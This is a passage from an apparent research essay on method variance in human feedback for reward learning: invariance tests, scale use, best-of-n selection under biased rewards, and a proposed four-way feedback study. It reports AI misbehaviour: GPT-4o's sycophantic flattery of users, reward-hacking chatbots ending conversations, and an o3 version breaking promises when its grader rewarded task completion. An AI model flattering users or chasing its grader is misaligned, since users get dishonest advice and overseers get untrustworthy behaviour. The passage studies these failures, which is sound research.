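| Comparisons | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Ratings | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Demonstrations | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.6 |

Every rating weight is half the corresponding comparison weight, so ratings and comparisons imply the same reward. The ratings are just noisier, with half the β. In both, one unit of accuracy is worth two units of warmth or five of length.

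The demonstration weights on accuracy and warmth are also half the comparison weights, so the weight on length should be 0.2. It is −0.6, and no value of β can change its sign. The effort of writing at length could explain the difference. If the annotator values a unit of length at 0.2 but the effort of writing it subtracts 0.8, her demonstrations will show a weight of −0.6.

The difference matters whenever length and accuracy favour different replies. Suppose two replies are equally warm, but one is 1 unit more accurate and 2 units longer. The comparison weights favour the longer reply by 2.8, which means choosing it 94% of the time. The rating weights favour it by 1.4, which means choosing it 80% of the time. The demonstration weights favour the shorter reply by 0.2.

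A check of convergent validity could easily miss this. If the three features vary independently and by the same amount across replies, the comparison and demonstration rewards correlate at 0.78. That looks like decent agreement between two measures of one construct, even though length raises one reward and lowers the other.

The weights also don't show which kind of feedback is wrong. Effort may have distorted the demonstrations, or the annotator may really prefer short messages and be too easily impressed by long ones when she sees two side by side. We single out length as the problem only because the other two weights imply the same multiplier. If the researchers had measured just accuracy and length, they would know that the trade-off between them differed but not which weight had changed.

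### The test that economists use

Economists have long pooled data from purchases and surveys to learn what people want. Purchases involve real money, but they cover only existing products and may depend on qualities that nobody recorded. Surveys can ask about products that don't exist yet, but people may answer differently when they aren't paying. Hensher, Louviere and Swait (1999), in *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory*, define two such sources as invariant when their weights are proportional. As a quick visual check, they suggest plotting one set of weights against the other. If the weights are proportional, the points lie on a straight line through the origin. In the example above, the points for the rating weights lie on such a line, but the point for the demonstration weight on length doesn't.

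A plot ignores sampling error, so economists also use a formal test that Swait and Louviere proposed in 1993. Applied to feedback, it has three steps:

1. Fit separate weights to each kind of feedback. Record each log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the answers people actually gave.
2. Fit one set of weights to all the data, but let each kind have its own scale, and record that log-likelihood.
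3. Calculate how much better the separate fits do:

$$\text{LR} = 2\big[(L_1 + \dots + L_M) - L_{\text{joint}}\big].$$

The separate fits always fit the data at least as well as the joint fit because they have more free parameters. With M kinds and K shared weights, the separate fits use MK weights. The joint fit uses K weights and M − 1 relative scales, since one kind serves as the reference. The difference in parameter count is MK − K − (M − 1), or (M − 1)(K − 1). If the weights are proportional, LR follows a chi-squared distribution with that many degrees of freedom in large samples.

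Three kinds of feedback and three features give 2 × 2 = 4 degrees of freedom, so if the kinds share weights, LR should exceed 9.49 only 5% of the time. Suppose the separate log-likelihoods add up to −2,370 and the joint one is −2,384. LR is then 28, and the researchers reject a shared set of weights. They drop the demonstrations and repeat the test with 2 degrees of freedom, where the cutoff is 5.99. If LR is now 2.4, they can pool comparisons and ratings. *Pooling Stated and Revealed Preference Data in the Presence of RP Endogeneity* (Helveston, Feit and Michalek, 2018) describes a less drastic option, which is to keep all the sources but estimate separate weights for the features that fail the test. In the example, demonstrations would still help to estimate the weights on accuracy and warmth.

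The test needs a probability model for every kind of feedback, and squared-error regression on the scores isn't a natural one for a five-point scale. A common alternative assumes that the annotator perceives the latent reward with some noise and reports the category it falls in. If ψ₃ and ψ₄ are the thresholds on either side of a 4, then

$$P(\text{score} = 4) = \sigma(\psi_4 - r) - \sigma(\psi_3 - r).$$

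With r = 1.5 and thresholds at 1 and 2.5, the annotator gives a 4 about 35% of the time. The thresholds don't have to be evenly spaced, so the step from 3 to 4 can be larger than the step from 4 to 5.

In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) model ratings this way and pool them with comparisons, demonstrations and emergency stops. They infer one shared reward, using a separate probability model for each kind of feedback. On simulated feedback, this did better than learning from a single kind. But they assume the shared reward exists and don't test whether separate rewards would fit the feedback better.

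Each kind of feedback keeps its own thresholds and constants in both the separate and the joint fits. Hensher and colleagues exclude constants from the test because constants absorb the average effect of everything the researchers left out. The test therefore checks metric invariance but not scalar invariance.

### What a rejection means

A rejection shows only that one set of weights with different scales doesn't fit all the data. Hensher and colleagues point out that the cause could be a difference in people's values, in the options they considered, or in how they chose between them. This ambiguity is especially likely with demonstrations, because researchers have to guess what else the annotator could have written.

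Researchers can also reject invariance when it holds. Helveston and colleagues simulated markets in which many customers chose from the same few sets of products, and found the test unreliable in those markets. Any quality missing from the model, such as a car's styling, affects every choice from the same set, so the errors aren't independent. The same could happen if hundreds of annotators judged the same ten pairs of replies and one reply contained a good joke. Repeated answers from one person cause a related problem. *Combining RP and SP data* warns that the standard joint estimation method treats these answers as independent, which isn't strictly valid.

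If a test doesn't reject a shared set of weights, the weights may be proportional, or there may be too little data to detect a difference. The sources can also be wrong in the same way. In one simulation by Helveston and colleagues, an unrecorded quality biased the weights from purchases, survey respondents exaggerated in the same direction, and the test did not reject shared weights. Ratings and comparisons that share a bias toward confident prose could also pass the test.

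Economists have mostly found proportional weights. Hensher and colleagues count more than a dozen tests with few serious rejections, and conclude that differences in noise explain many results that researchers had attributed to differences in preference. In one case, people choosing between rail and car in the Netherlands had proportional weights in their real trips and in a survey where they graded one option against the other. The survey's scale was 0.27 times that of the real choices, so its random errors were nearly four times as large.

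Many of these tests compared one set of choices with another, which is an easier case than comparing choices with ratings. *Combining and Comparing Consumers' Stated Preference Ratings and Choice Responses* (Conlon, Dellaert and van Soest, 2000) reports a test closer to AI feedback. In it, 909 Dutch yoghurt eaters imagined buying lunch in a cafeteria. Each person rated how likely they were to buy each of eight yoghurts, on a scale from 0 to 100, then made eight choices between two yoghurts or neither. The option to buy nothing gave both tasks the same zero point. The model let the ratings have their own scale and thresholds, and let weights vary between people.

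The researchers rejected the hypothesis that the same weights produced both the ratings and the choices. Price, live cultures and recyclable packaging counted for relatively more in ratings. Fat content and artificial flavouring, the two most important attributes, counted for slightly more in choices, as the prominence effect predicts. People may also have answered strategically, for example by exaggerating their dislike of high prices in the hope of cheaper yoghurt. Everyone rated before choosing, so practice could also explain some of the difference.

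But each person's weights in the two tasks were closely related. The model's parameter for this relationship, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly correlated), came out at 0.94. The model with shared weights predicted new choices as well as the one with separate weights, or slightly better. With about 14,500 answers, the test could detect differences too small to matter for prediction. A developer who finds that invariance fails should therefore check how much worse the pooled reward predicts new feedback before abandoning it.

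Conlon and colleagues also describe an earlier study with seven separate samples. After allowing for different scales, the researchers couldn't reject the hypothesis that ratings and choices implied the same weights, but the amounts people said they would pay implied different weights. That matches the betting experiments, where ratings were closer to choices than prices were.

### Estimating the noise in each kind

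Kinds of feedback can differ in noise and still have proportional weights, but a developer who pools them has to estimate their noise levels, because β sets how much each answer counts. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues studied the effect of a learner using the wrong β. Their simulated people moved through small grids where the reward depended on the cells' colours, and gave demonstrations, comparisons or instructions to stop.

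To estimate β, the researchers assigned each simulated person four known rewards and collected five pieces of feedback on each. They chose the β that made this feedback most probable, then used that β to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. When the simulated people made many mistakes, this worked much better than assuming β = 1, and about as well as knowing the true β.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the annotator slips and picks a reply that is 1 unit worse than the alternative. With β = 1, the true reward gives that choice a probability of 27%, so the true reward remains plausible. With β = 5, the probability is 0.7%, and one slip nearly rules out the true reward. Setting β too low does less harm. If an annotator always picks the best option, the true reward remains among the best explanations whatever β the learner assumes, and a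 low β only makes the learner less confident than it could be. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing low when the data don't allow a good estimate.

They also gave the simulated people consistent biases. Fitting β helped when people cared too much about immediate rewards or about the most intense moment of an experience, but made little difference when they overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Even where it helped, the learner that fitted β often did much worse than one that knew the exact bias.

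The study with real people had only seven participants, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations harder by using slippery controls. For each reward, they estimated β from the feedback on the other four. This improved learning from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was greatest when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request, because setting β = 1 for everything didn't account for the unreliable demonstrations. Because the researchers knew each reward, data like theirs could also show whether the weights inferred from demonstrations and comparisons were proportional, but only for assigned goals.

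Even at the same β, a learner can get more information from one kind of feedback than from another. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative when people made few mistakes, but comparisons were better when people made many. Suppose an annotator could write any of 100 messages, and only two are relevant to what the developer wants to know. One of those two is worth 1, and the other 99 messages are worth 0. With β = 1, she writes one of the two relevant messages less than 4% of the time. If the developer asks her to choose between those two, every answer is relevant, and she picks the better one 73% of the time. With a high β, she would nearly always write the best of the 100 messages, so a single demonstration would be evidence that the other 99 are worse.

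This is a reason to doubt the usual advice to start with demonstrations and refine the reward with comparisons, as Bıyık and colleagues did with their robot arm. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* proves that comparisons leave fewer possible rewards than demonstrations or corrections do. That does not settle the matter in favour of comparisons, because the proof concerns error-free feedback on every possible pair, including behaviour from different starting points, while Ghosal and colleagues measured the value of a single answer.

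### The same words read and heard

Recent studies of AI feedback give more direct evidence that people's zero points and thresholds move. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) took 100 conversations from PRISM, each with two possible replies, and converted the replies into speech. It randomly assigned its 94 participants to read the replies or listen to them. Participants scored both replies in a conversation on a slider from 1 to 100, then chose one or called it a tie. Each reply got about nine scores in each format. Changing the format is a good test of invariance because the words stay the same, although text and speech aren't different kinds of feedback.

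The scale's zero point differed between readers and listeners. Readers' scores were on average within half a point of the original PRISM scores, while listeners' scores were about 7 points higher. If a developer used text ratings to set a minimum score for acceptable replies and then applied that minimum to speech ratings, more replies would pass even though they were no better.

People also seemed to need a larger difference in scores to choose a winner when they read replies than when they listened to them. The chosen and rejected replies were 41.7 points apart on average for readers, compared with 27.9 for listeners. Broukhim and colleagues interpret this as a higher threshold for text. A wider spread of scores in text probably isn't the whole explanation. If readers had the same threshold as listeners and only spread their scores about one and a half times as widely, their gap for ties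 should have been larger too, but it was slightly smaller (3.3 points, compared with 3.9).

The same increase in length went with 4.9 more points from readers and 3.5 more from listeners. The researchers describe this as a weaker length bias in speech, but it could be another result of readers spreading their scores more widely, since 4.9 is 1.4 times 3.5. The weight of one feature can't show which explanation is right, because any two positive numbers are proportional. With K = 1, the test for proportional weights has (M − 1)(K − 1) = 0 degrees of freedom. The researchers would need at least one more feature, such as accuracy. If its effect was also about 1.4 times as large in text, the difference would be one of scale.

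A difference of scale can't change which reply gets the higher average score, though, and readers and listeners agreed on that for only 53 of the 100 conversations. Noise could explain part of this. The average scores had reliabilities of 0.74 in text and 0.81 in speech. If the differences between paired replies were equally reliable and both groups valued the same things, they should have agreed on the winner in about 78% of conversations. The real figure is probably lower, because some of that reliability comes from conversations where both replies were good or both were bad, which doesn't help identify a winner. The researchers could find it by splitting the readers in half and checking how often the halves agree. Unless that rate is close to 50%, people must have judged some replies differently when they heard them. The effect of speech varied from one conversation to the next, so it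 wasn't a general shift toward one sort of reply.

### How individuals use a scale

People also differ from each other in how they use the same scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, modelled each PRISM participant's scores as

$$\text{score} = a_j \, r + b_j + \text{error},$$

where r is the learned reward. The slope a_j sets how widely person j spreads their scores, and the offset b_j sets how high they score in general. Most people give too few ratings to estimate these well, so the method pulls each estimate toward the average, and pulls harder when the estimate is uncertain.

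A single line for all 1,394 participants predicted scores with a typical error of 25.5 points. Giving each participant their own line reduced the error to 23.3, an improvement of 8.6%. For the harm ratings in PluriHarms, the improvement was similar, at 9.7%. Most of the gain came from the offsets, and it remained when Raj shuffled the learned rewards to remove any information about the replies. People therefore differ mainly in how high their scores are overall, although an error of 23 points leaves most of the variation unexplained.

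Some of the offsets may reflect differences in reply quality rather than scale use. PRISM participants rated replies in their own conversations, so a person with a high average may have rated generously or received better replies. The learned reward corrects for this only partly, since it correctly predicted which reply a new participant preferred in just 64% of pairs.

The model predicted which of two replies a person preferred with 68.3% accuracy, with or without the individual lines. The lines couldn't affect accuracy because adding a constant to a person's scores or stretching them doesn't change their order. For the same reason, a person's comparisons can't reveal how they use a scale.

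The differences do matter when developers pool ratings from different people. Suppose a generous annotator adds 15 points to every score and a strict one subtracts 10. The generous annotator gives 75 to a reply worth 60, and the strict one gives 65 to a reply worth 75. A reward model fitted to the raw scores would rank the worse reply higher.

### Differences between kinds and between people

Invariance can fail across kinds of feedback, across groups of people, or both, and the remedies differ. When annotators read "helpful" differently, developers may mistake the resulting disagreement for a difference in preferences and fit a separate reward to each person. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should improve the question instead.

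To find such differences, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend methods from psychometrics such as differential item functioning, which tests whether people who match on the construct overall answer a particular question differently depending on their group. But researchers would have to know which groups to compare, and demographic categories may not be the right ones. Raj checked whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English predicted how people used the scale. After correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and the offset remained significant, and it explained 1.8% of the variation.

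Researchers can easily mistake one sort of failure for the other if different people give each kind of feedback. Suppose a developer asks doctors to compare medical replies and patients to rate them. Accuracy has twice the weight of warmth in the doctors' comparisons, but the two have equal weight in the patients' ratings. The table gives the weight on accuracy divided by the weight on warmth under two explanations of this difference.

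| | Doctors compare | Doctors rate | Patients compare | Patients rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors and patients have different values | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Comparing raises the weight on accuracy | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The developer sees only the doctors' comparisons and the patients' ratings, which give weights on accuracy of 2 and 1 under both explanations. If the two groups' values differ, someone has to decide whose should count, or the assistant could answer doctors and patients differently. Neither is needed if the groups share the same values and comparing simply raises the weight on accuracy. Collecting more comparisons from doctors and more ratings from patients wouldn't show which explanation is right, and the Swait-Louviere test would reject shared weights in either case.

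The two effects can also cancel out. Suppose doctors do care twice as much about accuracy as patients do, and rating halves the weight on accuracy for everybody. If doctors rate and patients compare, both ratios are 1. The developer would find proportional weights and pool the data, even though the groups have different values and measurement isn't invariant across the kinds of feedback.

Louviere et al. warn that researchers can make the same mistake, attributing an effect to the wrong source, when a survey gives each person a different set of questions. Random assignment, which Broukhim and colleagues used, prevents groups from differing systematically. It also helps to have each person give every kind of feedback, with the order varied between people.

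## When method variance corrupts a learned reward

A method effect in someone's answers does no harm until a developer fits a reward to them and uses it to train an assistant or select its replies. Even then, the effect does harm only under three conditions:

1. The reward model can learn the effect from something visible in the replies.
2. Training or selection can produce more of that feature.
3. The effect competes with the latent reward, so pursuing it leaves people with worse replies than they could have had.

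A constant shift in scores is harmless. If people who rate replies on a phone score all of them half a point too high, the gaps between their scores don't change.

A bias toward whichever reply comes second can also be harmless, because a reward model scores one reply at a time, without information about its position. If the developer randomizes the order, the bias only adds noise. But if one model's replies usually come second, the reward model can learn to favour that model's style.

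A liking for length is more dangerous because the reward model can see length and the assistant can always write more. Suppose a reply of L hundred words has a latent reward of −½(L − 2)², so 200 words is ideal, and comparisons add a bonus of b for every hundred words. The learned reward is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(L-2)^2 + bL,$$

which is highest at L = 2 + b. With b = 0.5, an assistant that maximizes the learned reward writes 250 words, which costs 0.125 units of latent reward. With b = 1, it writes 300 words and the cost is 0.5, so doubling the bonus quadruples the damage. If people truly didn't care about length, the assistant would write even more, but their latent reward wouldn't change.

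Not every dataset contains a bonus for length. In the human comparisons that Bansal and colleagues collected, the preferred and rejected replies both averaged 49.5 words.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a method effect that meets all three conditions. The researchers trained chatbots partly to earn "love" reactions from users. People generally gave these reactions at the end of a conversation, so the reward model learned to favour replies that sounded like endings. The chatbots trained on it asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The most heavily optimized one sometimes answered "Bye!" when a user typed only "ok". The researchers suggest maximizing love reactions only among replies that a separate reward model scores as very helpful.

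### Picking the best of n replies

The simplest way to use a learned reward is to keep the highest-scoring of n replies, which engineers call best-of-n. We can work out exactly how much of the improvement is real if we assume that

$$R = V + M,$$

where R is the learned reward, V is the latent reward and M is the method effect. Suppose V and M are independent across replies and follow normal (Gaussian) distributions with mean 0 and variances σ_V² and σ_M².

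The learned reward is then also normal, with variance σ_V² + σ_M². If z_n is the expected value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, the winning reply has an average learned reward of

$$z_n \sqrt{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_M^2}.$$

Next we need to know how much of a high score is latent reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that V and M share it in proportion to their variances. A reply with learned reward R therefore has an average latent reward of R × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_M²). Multiplying the two expressions gives

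$$E[V] = z_n \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_M^2}}, \qquad E[M] = z_n \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_M^2}}.$$

If both variances are 1, each part rises by z_n/√2, or about 0.71 z_n. Half the apparent gain is method effect.

| Replies generated | Gain in learned reward | Gain in latent reward | Gain in latent reward with no method effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
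| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

With this method effect, choosing from 64 replies is slightly worse than choosing from 16 without it. Generating more replies makes up for the loss only slowly, because z_n grows roughly like √(2 ln n). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this expression as an upper bound in its analysis of best-of-n.

The average proportions from Podsakoff and colleagues, 41% construct variance and 24% method variance, would be less damaging. If averaging removed the random error, 37% of the apparent gain would be method effect, and the latent reward would rise 79% as much as it would with a measure free of method variance.

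In this model the latent reward never falls, however many replies the developer generates. An independent Gaussian method effect wastes some of the selection but doesn't make the chosen reply worse than a random one. For that to happen, the method effect has to work against the latent reward. If c is the covariance between V and M, the gain becomes

$$E[V] = z_n \frac{\sigma_V^2 + c}{\sqrt{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_M^2 + 2c}}.$$

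With equal variances and a correlation of −0.5, the latent reward rises by only 0.50 z_n instead of 0.71 z_n. If the method effect has twice the standard deviation of the latent reward and their correlation is −0.6, the numerator is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so selection makes replies worse. The reply with the highest learned reward out of 64 has a learned reward 3.8 above average and a latent reward 0.3 below average.

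The correlation between length and quality can also change during training. Among an assistant's early replies, the longer ones may be better because the short ones leave things out. Once every reply is long, extra length is mostly padding.

### More annotators or more kinds of feedback

Suppose one annotator's random error also has a variance of 1, and the developer picks the best of 64 replies by the average score from k annotators. The latent reward rises by

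$$\frac{2.34}{\sqrt{1 + 1 + 1/k}},$$

which is 1.35 with one annotator and 1.62 with ten. Even with unlimited annotators it is only 1.66, because they all share the method effect.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that more comparisons led to better results, but they used a large reward model in place of human annotators and always marked the higher-scoring reply as preferred. These labels had no method effect, so more of them brought the learned reward closer to the true one.

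Adding a second kind of feedback can reduce method variance, which adding more annotators can't do. If the second kind's method effect is as large as the first's but unrelated to it, averaging the two kinds cuts the method variance in half. The gain from choosing the best of 64 then rises from 1.66 to 1.91, or to 2.10 with four such kinds. This requires every kind to measure the same construct on the same scale.

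The gain from averaging shrinks if the method effects are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between two of them, the gain is 1.77. If people favour confident prose equally in ratings and comparisons, averaging the two does not reduce that bias.

Mixing two kinds of feedback can even lower the gain. If the second kind's method effect has four times the variance of the first's, a plain average has a method variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, and the gain falls to 1.56. Giving the first kind four times the weight would raise the gain to 1.75, but the developer would have to know the variances. Fitting one reward to pooled data instead tends to give more influence to whichever kind has more answers, so a dataset of 90% comparisons and 10% ratings keeps most of the comparisons' method effect.

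### When the largest errors win

If the error is normally distributed, huge errors are extremely rare, so a very high learned reward usually means that the latent reward is high too. But suppose the learned reward is perfect except on one reply in a thousand. These replies are average in quality but contain something that the reward model overrates by an amount that varies far more than quality does.

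Among 64 replies, the chance that at least one is overrated is 6%, and the average gain in latent reward is still 2.2. Among 1,000, the chance is 63% and the gain falls to 1.2. Among 5,000, an overrated reply nearly always scores highest, so the gain is close to 0. A developer who tested only small values of n would miss the problem.

An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if such an error is independent of a latent reward with a much lighter tail, selecting for ever higher learned reward eventually yields replies of only average quality. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model may not prevent this, because under heavy-tailed error an assistant can earn an arbitrarily high learned reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model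 and being no better than it.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses best-of-n when the latent reward has a maximum. Results keep improving toward that maximum as n grows if the errors are independent and Gaussian. They level off below it if the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, and return to the average if the tails are heavy.

Gaussian errors can also make selection worse than choosing at random if they vary most among bad replies. The highest scores then go mainly to bad replies with large positive errors. In one simulation where this happened, the learned reward still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, so good accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't rule out this failure.

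Such failures seem to be uncommon in practice. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using 32 replies to each prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of them in coding, replies in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average. In the worst case, the program with the highest score of 32 from the reward model InternLM2-7B was correct 17 percentage points less often than a random one. Kwa and colleagues examined scores from two reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails, although they think the assumption of independent errors is probably false in practice.

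These tests covered all kinds of error in a learned reward, not just method effects. A length bonus is unlikely to have heavy tails by itself, because it grows steadily and replies have a maximum length. Larger errors are more likely on replies unlike any that annotators judged.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment shows why a fall in quality isn't enough to diagnose a method effect. As they selected or trained harder against the learned reward, the true reward rose and then fell. For best-of-n, they could describe it as

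$$d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where d measures how far selection has moved the outputs from the starting model's, and α and β are fitted constants (this β isn't the rationality parameter). The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β). Independent Gaussian errors can't produce a fall, so the errors must have had some other form. They came from imperfect learning, since the labels had no method effect.

Reinforcement learning changes the assistant itself and may make it pursue the score more directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares an earlier and a late training version of OpenAI's o3. The late version broke a promise 87% of the time after learning that its grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. For the earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

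### Choosing from 64 replies with two learned rewards

In 2023, Bansal and colleagues tested whether the kind of feedback used to train a reward model affects which replies best-of-n selects. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, with GPT-3.5-Turbo providing both kinds of feedback. Alpaca-7B then wrote 64 replies to each of 553 new instructions, and for each instruction, each reward model selected the reply it scored highest. Crowdworkers judged the selected replies against those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003, either by comparing them directly or by rating them separately.

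The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate. When the researchers picked a reply at random, the win rate was 33.9% under human comparisons.

| Reward model | Judged by human comparisons | Judged by human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on comparisons | +11.2 | +4.3 |
| Trained on ratings | +5.3 | +5.0 |

Learned method effects would produce this pattern. In the equal-variance example, choosing the best of 64 replies with a comparison-based reward raises latent reward and the comparison method effect by 1.66 each. If the method effects are unrelated, a judge who compares replies sees both gains, while a judge who rates them sees only the gain in latent reward.

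However, the reversal in the human results may be noise. One crowdworker made each judgment, so a win rate near 40% from 553 instructions has a standard error of about 2 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 3. The rating-trained model's lead of 0.7 points under ratings is therefore too small to distinguish from noise. The comparison-trained model's lead of 5.9 points under comparisons is about twice its standard error.

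Evidence that the better model depends on how people judge has to come from a difference between the two leads. They differ by 6.6 points, with a standard error of about 4 if the judgments are independent. The 95% interval runs from roughly −2 to 15, which includes zero. The true standard error is probably somewhat smaller, because ties count as half a win and both models answered the same instructions. The human data therefore suggest an effect but don't establish one.

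The same pattern appeared when the researchers used GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge and a different reward model, RoBERTa-Large. The comparison-trained version led by 3.4 points under comparisons and trailed by 5.7 under ratings. When they converted the ratings into comparisons and fitted both datasets with the same formula, the comparison-trained version still led by 2.3 points under comparisons and trailed by 4.0 under ratings, so the fitting method doesn't explain the whole pattern.

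These repeated results are good evidence that an AI annotator's method effects can pass through a learned reward into the replies that reward selects. They are weaker evidence about people, because no human feedback went into training. Human judges would favour the comparison-trained model only to the extent that they share GPT-3.5-Turbo's biases or that its comparisons measured quality better.

### The GPT-4o rollback

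In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, and that this feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies. The company believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

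A method effect in the thumbs data plausibly explains part of the problem. A reward model can detect agreement in the text, an assistant can always agree more, and agreeing more can make its advice less honest. But the case doesn't prove that a method effect caused the problem, because the update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs reward.

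Thumbs differ from annotators' judgments in who gives them as well as in form. They come from users reacting to replies about their own lives. A user who gives a thumbs-up to flattery may be accurately reporting that she enjoyed it. In that case, thumbs measure momentary satisfaction, which is a different construct from how good the advice is for her.

The tests before release had a related weakness. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, all of which could favour an agreeable assistant. The results were good, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway.

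The Decoder later reported that the version known internally as "HH" won these tests because users came back more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. It also reported sycophancy problems in the March version, which OpenAI restored. If so, the reward added in April can't be the only cause of the sycophancy.

Later research proposes a more general mechanism, in which biased comparisons produce a biased reward, which then biases behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes this mechanism and notes that it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or their interaction causes the increase in sycophancy. According to *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), the key condition is that agreement with the user already correlates with high reward among the starting model's replies.

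If agreement and the learned reward are jointly normal with a correlation of only 0.2, choosing the reply with the highest learned reward out of 64 raises agreement by 0.2 × 2.34, or almost half a standard deviation. This would happen whether the correlation came from a method effect or from something people value, so we can't tell from the increase which one caused it.

### Small errors in the model of the person

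A learner that ignores a method effect has a slightly wrong model of how people turn their values into feedback. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how wrong this can make the inferred reward. They measure the model's error by KL divergence, which is 0 when the model predicts the person's behaviour perfectly and grows as its predictions get worse.

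Hong and colleagues first show that an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead to an enormous error in the inferred reward if people can choose from a continuous range of actions, such as any steering angle. For any set of demonstrations, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but is unusually likely to take the precise actions in the data. Suppose one demonstration has a steering angle of 31.7 degrees. The person's true reward makes exactly 31.7 degrees much more likely, but hardly changes the probability of any range of angles around it. The learner's model omits this quirk, so the learner infers a different reward.

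Real biases are unlikely to match a dataset so perfectly. Hong and colleagues therefore look for a condition that excludes such cases. They require the logarithm of each action's probability to be strongly concave in the reward's parameters, for both the real person and the model. Roughly, each action has to point to one best explanation, and the fit has to get steadily worse as the parameters move away from it. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, making chocolate more rewarding should never make her switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

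$$\text{expected squared error in the reward parameters} \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{KL divergence},$$

where c is the minimum curvature. Feedback that barely distinguishes between rewards has a small c, which makes the guarantee weak.

The theorem concerns demonstrations, but we can apply the same calculation to the earlier example of comparisons that add 0.5 to the longer reply. Between equally good replies, the longer one wins 62% of the time, while the standard model with the correct reward predicts 50%. The KL divergence is only 0.03. If the weight on length must lie between −1 and 1, c is about 0.20, so the squared error is at most about 0.31. The actual error is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25, close to the limit.

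The guarantee therefore doesn't make this method effect harmless. It also doesn't limit the damage when a system optimizes the reward, only the error in the reward itself. Hong and colleagues point out that a new environment can magnify even a small disagreement between two rewards.

Their experiments were more encouraging. In grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, they simulated people who misunderstood the environment or cared too much about immediate rewards. Smaller errors in the model of the person led to smaller errors in the inferred reward. They also collected landings from 10 people, who often failed to account for gravity and crashed. As they made the model more like these people, the inferred reward improved. However, each task had only one unknown reward parameter, and they found a simple navigation problem where their concavity condition fails.

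*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found in simulations that treating biased people as if they followed the standard choice formula hurt reward inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a person who can see only a few steps ahead walks to a small nearby reward because she doesn't notice a larger one further away. The standard learner infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the larger one. A learner that accounts for how far ahead she can see doesn't make this mistake.

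## How to detect method variance in feedback data

To separate method effects from differences between people or replies, researchers need the same people to give several kinds of feedback on the same tasks. The best-known public datasets don't meet this condition for all four kinds, so researchers would have to collect new data.

### A study with all four kinds of feedback

Suppose researchers write 40 requests where both accuracy and warmth matter, such as asking how to warn a friend about a drug's side effects. For each request, they prepare a reference reply of middling quality and four other replies, which makes 160 replies to judge. Two of the four have the same content, but padding makes one twice as long.

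The researchers recruit 120 people. Each person works on 8 requests and gives all four kinds of feedback:

- She rates two replies to each request from 1 to 7 on accuracy, warmth and overall quality.
- She compares each of those replies with the reference reply on the same three questions, using seven options from "much worse" to "much better".
- She corrects one of the two replies in three passes, fixing factual errors first, then cold phrasing, then anything else.
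- She writes her own reply to each request. For two of the eight, she assembles it from ready-made sentences instead of typing.

Every comparison includes the reference reply, so each of the other replies gets its own score. For corrections, the score is the number of changes the rater makes, with fewer being better, because the share of text left unchanged would favour long replies. The assembled messages help separate effort from preference. If people assemble long messages but write short ones, the written ones are probably short because typing takes effort.

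The table shows one person's workload, assuming 20 seconds per rating, 30 seconds per comparison, two minutes per correction pass and five minutes per message.

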